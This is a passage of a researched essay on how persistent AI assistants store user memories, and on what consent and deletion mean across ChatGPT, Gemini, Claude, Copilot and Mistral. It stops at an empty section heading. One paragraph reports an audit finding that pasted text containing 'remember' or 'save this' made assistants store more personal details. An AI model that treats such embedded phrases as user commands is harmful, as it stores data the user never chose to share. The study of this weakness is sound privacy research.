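# Consent and Deletion for Memory in Persistent AI Assistants

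## How assistants remember, and what consent and deletion mean

A persistent AI assistant keeps information about its user, called memory, and reuses it in later conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude all do this in some form. Somebody who mentions in March that they are vegetarian can ask for dinner ideas in June and get meatless suggestions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of short notes. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company was moving users to a background process that draws on many past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the person.

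Whether users have agreed to this, and what it would take to delete something later, depend on where the product stores the information, which users can't easily tell from the chat window.

### Why a language model keeps nothing by itself

The language model inside an assistant is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and the model then uses them to compute what text should come after the text it receives. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compares this to calling a stateless function, which retains nothing between calls. Thousands of servers load the same file, and chatting does not change it.

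Even within one conversation, the model has no record of the previous message, so the application sends it the exchange so far, or a shortened version, with each new message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide to AI memory from the law firm ZwillGen (Loomba and Leong, 2026), describes the model as "being handed its notes again and again."

The context is the text that the application sends each time. Products keep past material outside the model, in a memory store, and choose a small part of it for each new prompt. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives reasons not to include everything a user has ever written. A few years of chats and uploaded documents can exceed the input limits of the models in that study, which range from 400,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long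 input, and in the standard design the amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length.

### The memory loop

Most memory systems run some version of the loop described in *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026). When a new message arrives, the software searches the store for related memories and puts what it finds into the context with the message. The model then writes a reply. A model also writes new memories: extracted facts, corrections to older facts, or a summary of the session. The software saves these in the store, where the next search can find them.

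The search usually compares meanings rather than matching words. A separate model turns each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 in Ohrimenko's experiments), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to the new message and compares the lists, often by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the two lists treated as vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Ohrimenko's experimental system returns the five best matches, ignoring any that score 0.25 or lower.

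The writing step matters more for consent. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in an open-source memory layer of the same name. A language model receives the latest message and reply, a running summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and returns a few candidate facts. For each candidate, the software fetches the ten most similar memories already in the store. The model then chooses whether to add the fact, merge it into an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. The user takes no part in these choices, so "delete" here does not mean deletion at a user's request.

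Other designs differ in when they save memories and how they store them. The system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) extracts facts only once every few sessions and merges similar ones after fifty new facts have accumulated. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a product with no search index, in which a model compresses the history into a dated log that stays in the context permanently. ChatGPT's early saved memories depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI later added a background process that needs no such cue, and presents this as an improvement because people mention most useful things in passing.

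The model writes new memories partly from old ones, because retrieved memories are in its context as it writes. Ameur and colleagues ran a model over 2,795 turns of recorded conversation and got 967 derived memories, meaning summaries, extracted facts or other items that the system wrote from what people said. They point out that a fact may paraphrase a message and a summary may repeat a detail from an earlier summary, and that the memory store doesn't track either.

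### The three places where a disclosure can end up

In an invented example, Dana asks a generic assistant on Monday to help soften an email asking her manager for Thursday mornings off. She tells the assistant, but not her manager, that she has just learned she has multiple sclerosis. The assistant drafts a polite email that doesn't mention the illness, and Dana sends it and closes the window. A week later, the diagnosis exists in at least four forms.

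| Form | Content | Author | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Dana's message and the assistant's reply | Dana and the model | Chat log |
| Saved fact | "Dana has multiple sclerosis" | The model | Memory store |
| Summary | "Dana is rearranging her work after a recent MS diagnosis" | The model | Memory store |
| Embedding | A list of numbers computed from the saved fact | The embedding model | Search index of the memory store |

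On Tuesday she asks where to go on holiday in August. The search returns the saved fact, and since heat worsens the symptoms of many people with the disease, the assistant suggests Norway rather than Seville. The model then saves another memory, "Dana prefers cool destinations," although Dana never said so. It wrote this note only because of her illness, which the note does not mention.

(Not every product would behave this way. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details such as health information on its own initiative, unless the user explicitly asks.)

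A user's disclosure can reach the chat log, the memory store, and the model's weights. The chat log and the memory store are separate, and OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The disclosure reaches the weights only if the provider uses conversations for training.

When an assistant saves Dana's diagnosis to ordinary memory, it adds a row to a database and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To change the weights, the provider has to collect conversations, train the model further on them, which engineers call fine-tuning, and release the changed model. In personal ChatGPT accounts, a setting named "Improve the model for everyone" governs this, and while it is on, OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information. A change to the weights affects everyone who uses the model, whereas the database row affects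 only answers to Dana.

Many users misunderstand how this memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mostly about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that memory lasted only as long as one dialogue window. Others thought it was continuous training, and one of them worried that the company had used the data for training "from the very beginning." Several said they did not know how it worked. The sample is too small, and too young and well educated, to show how common each belief is. Anyone who thinks closing the window erases the memory will not look for the saved fact, and anyone who thinks every remark goes straight into the model may see no point in deleting anything.

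The first belief was roughly right when ChatGPT had no memory. Willison noted in May 2025 that ChatGPT's newly expanded memory had brought the product closer to what most people already assumed. He described the result as a dossier on past interactions that the system applies to every future chat.

Keeping an assistant's memories separate from the model's weights is a design choice. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent agents, describes experimental systems that write experience into small add-on sets of weights while the agent runs. This makes recall fast and reduces the compute it needs, but an item can no longer be deleted like a row in a database. Ding and colleagues found no system of this type that could trace a behaviour to the update behind it and reverse that update. Loomba and Leong note that what an application saves usually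 sits in storage that staff can search, much like any other database of personal information, with the familiar legal duties of access, correction and deletion, whereas weights are far more opaque.

### What counts as consent

The best-known definition of consent is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action, according to the text reproduced in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How Informed Consent is described in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that India's data protection law sets very similar conditions, including easy withdrawal. EU law also lets companies process personal data on grounds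 other than consent, so a provider may be able to keep memories lawfully without it. The definition is still a useful standard for judging what a user has really agreed to.

Dana's case falls well short of this standard. Consent is informed when the person knows what will happen, and Dana knew only that she was getting help with an email. It is specific when it covers a stated purpose. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), which issues guidance on the regulation, considers "improving user experience" too vague and wants separate consents for separate purposes. Under the Indian rules, model training would be a new purpose and need fresh consent. Consent is freely given if Dana could refuse without losing out, and the EDPB does not count it as free when a company bundles it with non-negotiable terms. Consent is revocable if withdrawing it has some effect, which for memory means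 that deletion has to work.

The default setting also affects consent. An opt-in design keeps memory off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out design keeps it on until the user turns it off. The opt-out design therefore treats silence as the affirmative action that the legal definition of consent requires.

Some writers doubt that consent can work for AI at all. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) compares AI with medicine, where a patient agrees to a particular procedure with known risks, performed by identifiable people within a set period. AI systems involve many actors and stages, and their outcomes are hard to foresee. Memory makes outcomes hard to foresee in another way. On Monday nobody, including the provider, could have told Dana that her diagnosis would affect a holiday suggestion, because the later question had not yet come up. This suggests at least that one agreement at the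 start cannot cover saving a fact, using it in an unrelated conversation, inferring something new from it and training on it. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues wanted similar distinctions. They asked for explicit consent when the system creates a memory, limits on the purposes it can serve, and direct control over what the system infers.

### Four things that go by the name of deletion

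Suppose Dana now tells the assistant to forget her diagnosis, and it replies that it has. That reply is consistent with at least four different outcomes.

*Hiding* removes information from view or from the conversation, but the system can still read it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a topic but does not delete the original source. Dana's assistant might keep steering her away from hot places but stop saying why.

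*No longer using* the information goes further. The record stays on disk, but the software keeps it out of every future context. Ohrimenko accepts this as a valid form of deletion because the goal is for the model never to see the message again, and marking it "unavailable" achieves that if the software enforces the mark. A version of Mem0 similarly flags outdated facts as invalid without removing them. Gradual fading, in which a system lowers the rank of old memories, falls short of this standard. Ding and colleagues note that the right query can still retrieve a faded memory.

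*Erasing from storage* means that the record is gone, so that somebody who stole the disks could not read it. This takes more than removing a database row. Ameur and colleagues list what tends to survive: old rows in the unused pages of the database file, old embeddings in the index, and last night's backup. Old embeddings matter because software can largely reconstruct a text from them. The same researchers read the code of one Mem0 release and found that its delete operation wrote the memory's old text into a history table. Providers may also keep copies on purpose for a while. OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

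*Removing influence on a model* applies only if Dana's conversation was used in training. The trained model has no row containing the conversation that a provider could erase. Machine unlearning research tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A provider could erase every stored file about Dana without changing a model that had learned from her messages.

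Each of these can also apply to some copies and not to others. Even if the assistant erases the saved fact completely, including from disk and backups, the summary and Monday's chat still show that Dana has a recent MS diagnosis. A promise to delete therefore has to specify both what happens to a copy and which copies are covered. A search for her illness would probably miss one of them, "Dana prefers cool destinations."

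### Where the four views part

People who accept all of this still disagree about when the user should have a say. OpenAI stores memories by default and lets users correct them, arguing that a memory built only on instruction misses most of what is useful and soon goes stale. Others, including Zhang and colleagues' interviewees, want approval before anything is stored. A third approach uses standing rules to keep out whole classes of information, a subject that *What should AI forget?* (2026) calls "negative space governance." A fourth lets users read and edit the store themselves. *nanoMuse* (2026), which describes an open-source personal agent, imagines the store as plain files that a person can open, correct, delete and take elsewhere. These approaches can overlap. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, found one person who wanted the assistant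 to ask before using a memory and another who wanted to edit the store, and it interprets the two wishes as different layers of control. But the approaches depend on different conditions. Correcting afterwards makes sense only if users can see what the assistant holds and deletion reaches the derived copies, and editing a store won't help once a disclosure has shaped a model's weights. Asking first and setting rules depend less on deletion and more on users' patience and foresight. It also matters whether memory makes people trust an assistant more or confide in it less, and what they complain about, or sue over, when memory goes wrong.

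## Remembering by default and letting users correct it later

Memory is on by default in personal accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five assistants carried out in June and July 2026, reports the same for Grok and the companion app Replika. Of the seven products it lists, only Mistral's assistant leaves memory off until the user turns it on. The other providers save what seems useful and leave users to correct or delete it afterwards.

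### Why providers store first

Providers defend remembering by default largely on the grounds that people can't tell, while they are talking, which details they will want the assistant to have later. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it recommends a trigger that suits the photographer's camera and housing, and adds that a single trigger probably won't work with both of their flash models. The photographer had described this equipment in earlier chats and probably hadn't thought of it as something to save.

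In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, compares the first version of memory to a notebook for jotting things down. OpenAI then made memory more automatic, so that if a user has talked about training for a marathon, ChatGPT takes that into account when helping them in other conversations.

Dana's holiday suggestion is a similar case. Nobody could foresee it, which is a reason not to call her agreement informed. The providers instead see it as a reason for the assistant to keep the detail, since she can't know when it will help her.

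They also argue that repeating oneself is tiresome. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives small examples from home and work. In one, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, promises subscribers no more "starting over from scratch." Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* makes the same argument about office work, with the example of a user who asks for a draft update to their manager and doesn't have to explain who the manager is or how she likes updates written.

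These benefits are real. OpenAI's own tests of memory measure whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts, follows the user's preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and the 2026 version does better than its predecessors. But none of the tests measures whether the user wanted ChatGPT to keep those facts.

The providers answer that question with settings. OpenAI repeats the phrase "You're in control" in its 2024 announcement and later updates to it. Google uses nearly the same words about Gemini, where the setting for past chats is on by default but "you remain in control." With that control, a wrong guess about what to keep does little harm, because the user can fix it. The Axios reporter once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and it has since remembered that the reporter doesn't care for them. If the reporter had only been tired of lentils that week, one correction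 would fix the memory.

### From a list of notes to a summary that keeps changing

How easily users can correct a memory depends on the design, which OpenAI has changed several times for ChatGPT. It began testing saved memories with a small share of users in February 2024, before the wider launch in April. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. That September, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT updated a memory, with a link to the full list. This version comes closest to letting users correct memories later, because they learned of a new entry when ChatGPT wrote it and could read and delete it.

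In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations as well as its list of notes. Free users got a lighter version in June. People who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out. For everyone else, the memory setting they had left on when it covered only the list now also covered their chat history.

In the middle of an experiment, Willison realised that ChatGPT could tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, and he had to start again. He objected that a complicated set of extra conditions could now invisibly affect the model's output. His complaint is about chat-history memory in particular, because a person can check a list of thirty notes before running a test but can't easily check the influence of two years of conversation.

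*ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the current design on 4 June 2026, the day it launched. OpenAI started with paying users in the United States, and a roughly fivefold cut in computing cost let it plan the same system for free users. The background process that rewrites the memory also updates it as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026. With the old list, ChatGPT might keep recommending Singapore restaurants after the user had flown home.

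So the rewriting fixes a real fault, but it also means that a user's correction may not last. Deleting an entry from the older list removes a fixed piece of text, whereas software will rewrite a corrected summary from chats that may still contain the old information. Users can go back to the list where that option is available.

### Who decides when nobody touches the settings

Settings help only the people who find them. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research by Habib and colleagues in which users struggled to find the right settings page and to understand opt-out controls. If most people never change the default, the provider has in effect decided for them.

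The evidence for this is weaker than the argument's popularity suggests. Habib and colleagues studied opt-outs on conventional platforms, not the memory of an AI assistant, and OpenAI's posts don't say how many people turn memory off. Even a very low figure would be hard to interpret, since both satisfied users and users who had never heard of the setting would leave it alone. The second group would include people who believe, as some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees did, that memory ends with the chat window.

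Jarin and colleagues cite a study in which users had not initiated 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI could fairly take this as proof that a memory that saved only what users asked it to would be almost empty, but it is equally good evidence that hardly anyone chose what their assistant remembers.

The best reply to the argument from defaults is that every setting has a default. If memory were off at the start, most people would leave it off, and many who would have liked it would keep explaining their camera equipment for years. Either default will be wrong for some users, and a provider can argue that keeping too much is the easier mistake to fix, because a user can delete an unwanted memory but can't recover a detail the assistant never kept.

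Assistants keep past conversations by default, which weakens the case for also remembering by default. OpenAI explains that if a user turns memory on later, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in the history. Somebody who starts with memory off and changes their mind after a year would therefore lose little. An unwanted memory, however, can have effects before anyone corrects it. ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to word a web search, and deleting the memory afterwards doesn't undo the search. Microsoft's Copilot may use saved memories to personalize advertisements.

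The providers' choices also suggest that they don't consider remembering by default appropriate in every case. Anthropic leaves memory off in its Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. It also keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of Claude's memory by default, even in personal accounts. OpenAI leaves the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter protected health information while using the feature, because the contract for such data doesn't cover it. Google asks people to opt in before Gemini can draw on their Gmail or photos for personalization. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists consent as the legal basis for Memory in the EU and the UK, where a setting that is already on would not meet the legal definition of consent.

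On balance, the case for remembering by default is good for details about lentils or camera housings, where a wrong guess does little harm and the user will probably notice it. It is much weaker for a diagnosis, where the person may have more to lose and the case depends on corrections actually working.

### What ChatGPT's controls do

OpenAI sets out the controls on its help page, which stood as follows in late October 2026. Not every account has all of them.

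| Action | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Memory off | Stops ChatGPT from using memory to personalize replies | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns Memory on again |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the subject | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
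| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the remembered information shown in the memory summary and turns Memory off | Past chats |
| Delete a chat | Removes that conversation | Possibly a saved memory made from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using it for personalization | Mentions of the same thing in past chats |
| Disconnect an app | Ends ChatGPT's access to the app | Past chats that already used the app's content |

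In nearly every row, the conversations remain. This is reasonable, because someone annoyed by a personalized answer may not want to lose a year of work. But the assistant can also draw memories from those chats, so a user who turns Memory off and later turns it on again may find the same facts back. An earlier version of OpenAI's help text said directly of the saved list that turning saved memory off "won't delete anything that's already been remembered."

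In ChatGPT, turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history," but turning off only "Reference chat history" leaves saved memories on. A user who wants ChatGPT to stop drawing on old conversations could easily turn off only the chat history setting and still get replies based on something saved in 2024.

According to the help page, the deadline for deletion under "Reference chat history" is 30 days, and OpenAI may keep the log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days. The page gives no period for deleted chats.

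"Delete and turn off memory" sounds like the most complete option, and its description needs careful reading. OpenAI says that it deletes the remembered information *shown in the summary*. The company also says that the summary is a high-level view and may leave out details, so the promise is narrower than the name of the button. (How much users can see of what an assistant holds is a large subject of its own.)

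Users cannot turn off what OpenAI calls "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations." These uses continue when Memory is off and also apply to temporary chats, which otherwise create no memories. There are plausible reasons for this exception, since an assistant that forgot every warning sign at the end of a conversation would be easier to misuse and might miss a user in danger. But the memory page does not define a high-risk situation or say how long the relevant context lasts, so users can't judge how limited these uses are.

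### Removing one diagnosis

Suppose that Dana's assistant is ChatGPT and that her account has all these controls. ChatGPT would not normally save a diagnosis on its own initiative, so suppose also that she told it to remember hers, to save explaining it again. Since then she has put a letter from her neurologist in the Library, where ChatGPT keeps files, and connected her Gmail account, which contains reminders from the clinic. Now she wants ChatGPT to have none of it. She would have to do the following:

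1. Delete Monday's chat about the email to her manager, and every other chat that mentions the illness, including archived ones and any in which ChatGPT used the letter or the reminders.
2. Delete the neurologist's letter from the Library.
3. Disconnect Gmail, or find and delete the clinic's messages there.
4. Delete "Dana has multiple sclerosis" from her saved memories.
5. Read through the other saved memories and delete "Dana prefers cool destinations," which came from the diagnosis without naming it.
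6. Open the memory summary and delete anything there that refers to her illness.
7. Check her custom instructions, the standing guidance she has written for ChatGPT, in case she mentioned it there.
8. Wait, because OpenAI says that deletions and memory updates can take time to spread, and then check.

The order matters because if she cleaned up the summary first and left the chats until the weekend, the background process could extract the diagnosis from them again before then.

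Dana can also disclose her illness again by checking whether ChatGPT remembers it, for example by typing "Do you still know that I have multiple sclerosis?" in an ordinary chat. The same happens if she asks it in conversation to forget the illness. ChatGPT may delete the saved memory, but her request, which names the diagnosis, stays in her chat history. A temporary chat with personalization left on is a safer way to check, because it can use existing memories but doesn't create new ones. She can also look for chats she overlooked in Sources, a list that may appear under a reply and show which chat, memory, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI notes that the list may not show every factor.

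After all eight steps, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for another month, and any model it had already trained on the chats would be unchanged.

Saving the diagnosis took Dana one sentence, but removing it may take an hour and requires her to remember where she mentioned it. Many people in her position would probably press "Delete and turn off memory" instead, which would erase everything useful ChatGPT had saved about them and still leave Monday's chat in their history. OpenAI's list of places to look is clear enough, but users who didn't foresee the problem have to make the corrections themselves, and the work grows with every conversation in which the subject comes up.

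### How other assistants compare

Dana would find different rules at Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies describe their rules in help pages, including Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

| Product and date | Memory in a new personal account | Steps to remove the diagnosis | Easy to miss |
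|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, July 2026 (app steps as of March) | On for past chats; connected apps need an opt-in | Delete every chat that mentions it, delete any saved entry, and disconnect any app that contains it | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
| Claude, August 2026 | On, except for sensitive topics | Delete the topic in the memory settings, and delete the chats separately | Deleting a chat does not remove memories made from it |
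| Copilot app, August 2026 | On, according to Jarin and colleagues in mid-2026 | Delete the entry under "Saved memories," and delete the chats separately | Turning saved memories off deletes none of them |

Gemini has used past chats by default since August 2025, when a "Personal context" page replaced the older page for saved information (9to5Google, 2025). Google's help pages explain why a single deletion is not enough. Gemini may still find the information in a past chat if the user only disconnects an app, or in the app if the user only deletes the chats. Deleting an email in Gmail may not change Gemini's answers for days.

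Gemini also has a chat storage setting, Keep Activity, which is on by default for adults. When it is on, Google deletes activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Google still keeps conversations for up to 72 hours if the user turns it off. The three-year rule for reviewed chats is the most serious limit on correction in the table, because Dana cannot shorten it afterwards. Google disconnects those chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, which reduces the risk but would not help much if Dana had named herself, her manager and her illness in one message.

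Claude is the easiest of the three for Dana. With the default settings, it would not have saved her diagnosis. If she had chosen to include sensitive topics, turning that setting off later would remove every sensitive item from memory in one step. She would still have to delete the chat herself.

Jarin and colleagues report that Replika's memory is also on by default. In all five products they tested, including Replika, they found that some information remained available after deletion. Li and colleagues also examined Meta AI, but between November 2024 and January 2025, and settings from that period are a poor guide to how Meta AI works in late 2026.

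The rules also change, so steps that once deleted a memory may no longer do so. In the older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's memory within 24 hours. Since Anthropic moved its other users to the new version in 2026, deleting a conversation leaves the memory in place for them. Copilot has changed similarly. According to the help text for what appears to be the older app, turning off personalization and memory made Copilot forget its memories of past conversations. In the app released on 18 August 2026, turning off saved memories deletes nothing.

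In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Microsoft's office software, turning off personalization from chat history deletes what Copilot had inferred from past conversations, but Copilot restores those memories if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days. This helps someone who turned it off by accident. Dana, though, might conclude that the memories had never been deleted, and she would be partly right, because they can still be restored during those 30 days.

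Copilot Chat with a Microsoft 365 account departs from the usual pattern in another way. Saving memories is on by default, but Copilot asks the user before saving something that seems worth keeping.

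## Asking before remembering

Copilot Chat asks before it saves something, which reflects a stricter view that an assistant should store nothing about a person until that person agrees. Providers can do this by making the whole memory feature opt-in, saving only what the user tells the assistant to remember, or asking the user to approve each proposed memory, which is called per-item approval.

| Design | What the user knows when choosing | What a yes covers |
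|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for the whole feature | That the assistant will save useful details, but not which ones | Everything the assistant later decides to save, until the user turns memory off |
| "Remember this" | The fact, but not how the assistant will word it or when it will come up again | That fact, in any later conversation |
| Per-item approval | The exact text of the proposed memory, but not its later uses | That entry |

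### Why ask first

Silence isn't consent, so a provider that remembers by default is guessing what people who haven't spoken want. Agreeing to one use isn't agreeing to another. Jarin and colleagues build their audit around people who give an assistant personal details to finish a task, such as drafting an email, and don't expect it to keep those details. Dana is in this position. The assistant differs from a friend who had helped with the email, who would remember the illness and would be thoughtless to recommend Seville in August. Dana chooses which friends to tell, and she can usually guess what they will do with the news, but she couldn't guess what the assistant would do with it. Jarin and colleagues accept that some users share details because they want personalization, and for those users answering a question takes one tap.

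The practical argument is stronger than either of these because it doesn't depend on any theory of consent. Removing the diagnosis from ChatGPT took eight steps. A single refusal at the start would have prevented that memory and every later one derived from it. If the assistant had asked on Monday and Dana had said no, Tuesday's search would have found no diagnosis, and the model would have had no reason to write "Dana prefers cool destinations."

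This works only if the refusal covers the conversation as well as the saved fact. Dana's message is still in the chat log, available to chat-history memory and perhaps to training. If a product asks before saving a memory but reads old conversations freely, it can still recall what the user refused to let it save, and a user who has just pressed "no" is likely to think it can't.

### One yes for everything

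Of the assistants Jarin and colleagues list, only Mistral's does not have memory on by default. Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?* says that a pop-up with an "Enable Memories" button appears the first time a user logs on. Once the user clicks it, the assistant saves whatever it judges useful without asking again. The user therefore agrees before writing any messages, when they know least.

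The click allows the assistant to save many kinds of information. Mistral lists health among the things its assistant may remember, so it may save a peanut allergy that a user mentions. But Mistral designed Memories to leave out social security numbers and banking data, and to save only what users state, not what it infers from their messages. If that works, the assistant could save Dana's diagnosis but not an inference that she likes cool places.

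Mistral asks everyone who wants memory to accept the processing of both sensitive and ordinary information. It admits that it cannot yet reliably tell the two apart in what people type, and it doesn't want to process the sensitive data of anyone who has refused. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives a different legal ground for each. The company relies on explicit consent for sensitive data and, for everything else, on its "legitimate interest" in offering a personalized service, which doesn't require consent. Users accept both with one button, and most won't know that the legal grounds differ.

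Mistral AI's *Memories* says that on the Free, Pro, Student and Team plans, the company may also train its models on the same user's prompts that include memories, unless the user opts out. Someone who thought carefully about the pop-up could still miss this setting.

The exception may not last. Mistral has renamed the assistant from Le Chat to Vibe, and since 22 September 2026 it has been merging the chat tab into a single interface, starting with self-serve accounts. Memories belongs to the old tab. Mistral now calls it a legacy feature and points users to a replacement, Knowledge, which stores a broader range of information. In doing so, the company does not state whether Knowledge also stays off until the user turns it on.

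OpenAI requires two agreements before anyone can use the rewritten form of memory in ChatGPT for Healthcare or in Enterprise accounts with a Regulated Workspace. An owner or administrator must first make it available to particular roles. Members in those roles then choose whether to use it, and they can confine it to one project. OpenAI advises owners to review who will get access and to remind those people not to enter protected health information. These members know more than Mistral's new users do, because someone has explained a specific risk to them. Patients whose details a hurried clinician might type in have not agreed to this, and they depend on staff to keep that information out.

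One-time consent can be better informed when a product has a narrow purpose. Vaquill, a research assistant for lawyers, keeps memory off until the user switches it on, then saves details automatically. It publishes a list of what it extracts, including jurisdiction, practice area, preferred citation style and current research topics. A lawyer can quickly read the list and see that saved research topics might reveal something about a client. A general assistant can't offer such a short list because people use it for everything from tax returns to divorces.

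### Only when told to remember

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but ChatGPT has saved most of them unasked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 96% figure that Jarin and colleagues cite, examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT accounts and found that only 84 followed an explicit request. Those 84 came from 25 of the 65 people who had any memories, so if ChatGPT had saved memories only on request, the other 40 would have had none. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save," so they may have missed some that users phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

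Defenders of the rule can reply that memory should be empty for someone who never asked the assistant to remember anything. That is fair if those 40 people knew they could ask, but some presumably didn't, and the rule gives them no occasion to find out.

An assistant that stores only on command also has to distinguish the user's instructions from text the user has pasted in. Pasted notes, drafts and forwarded emails often contain phrases like "remember" or "save this." Jarin and colleagues gave assistants pasted text containing such phrases, followed by a request for an ordinary task, and compared the results with conversations that had no such phrases. With the phrases present, Copilot stored 25% more of the invented users' personal details, and Claude 15% more.

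### Approving each memory

The clearest examples of assistants that ask users to approve each memory come from workplace software. Seeq's *AI Assistant Memories* describes an assistant for people who analyse data from industrial plants. Every new memory starts as "pending," even one the user has asked for, and the assistant can't use it until the user approves it. When the assistant proposes a change to an existing memory, the user can compare the old text with the new. Lodgix's *AI Assistant Memory in Unified Inbox* describes a similar step for managers of holiday rentals. If a staff member answers a guest's question with information the assistant didn't have, such as a house rule, the software may suggest saving it, but it saves nothing without approval.

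Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) explains why a company might choose this design. Augment makes a coding assistant that used to write memories on its own. Developers could check them only by opening the raw file, and poor entries piled up. Now a line such as "1 Pending Memory" appears in the summary after the assistant's turn, and the developer can approve, edit or discard the draft. The company's main worry was quality. A wrong memory about a codebase makes the assistant perform worse, so developers have more reason to read the drafts than somebody chatting about dinner does.

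Per-item approval gives the user the most information of the three designs, because it shows the sentence itself. But a pending memory is already stored text about the user, so the system asks only before using it. A strict version would also have to delete drafts that the user ignores.

Asking before remembering also requires a distinct item to approve. This suited ChatGPT's original list of short notes, but the summary that ChatGPT now keeps rewriting has no fixed entries, which makes this form of consent harder to offer. OpenAI could show users each change, as Seeq does, but a background process that revises the whole summary at once would produce changes that are long, frequent and tedious to read.

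### How many questions that would mean

The sample from Dash and colleagues allows a rough count of the interruptions. The conversations contained 22,971 user messages and produced 2,050 memories. For someone who sends 20 messages a day, a figure chosen for illustration, the sum is:

- 22,971 ÷ 2,050 ≈ 11.2 messages for each memory
- 20 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 1.79 approval requests a day
- 1.79 × 365 ≈ 650 approval requests a year

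This is probably too high. The 22,971 messages come only from the 1,058 conversations in which ChatGPT wrote a memory. Everyone in the study had at least 100 conversations, so the 65 people with memories had at least 6,500 in total, and the sample includes at most about a sixth of them. If the missing conversations averaged five messages each, the rate would fall to about one request for every 24 messages, or about 300 a year. But some of the missing conversations may date from before ChatGPT had memory, and excluding those would raise the rate. A reasonable estimate for the old list of notes is 300 to 650 requests a year, and heavy users would see more.

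At five seconds each, answering 650 requests takes less than an hour a year, about as long as Dana might spend removing one diagnosis. The burden is on the user's attention, since each request arrives while they are trying to do something else.

People who meet the same question again and again tend to stop reading it, a problem usually called consent fatigue. Many people respond to cookie notices and app permission prompts by pressing whatever closes them. *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, published by the memory-tool vendor MemoryPlugin, predicts that a person who approves a hundred memory suggestions in a row will "rubber-stamp" them. If that happens, asking could leave users worse off than not asking. If Dana carelessly approved 650 entries, the provider would have a record of 650 explicit consents, whereas a provider that remembers by default couldn't claim that Dana agreed to each one.

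Memory requests differ from cookie notices. A cookie notice typically asks about companies the reader has never heard of, in tedious language, and refusing can take longer than accepting. A memory request can be one plain sentence about the person reading it, with yes and no side by side. "Save that you have multiple sclerosis?" is hard to skim past. MemoryPlugin's prediction also concerns a long list, and answering two requests a day is a different experience. The fatigue objection is therefore plausible, particularly for dull entries about bullet points and file formats, but it doesn't show that people would carelessly approve the entries that matter most to them.

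### Asking less often

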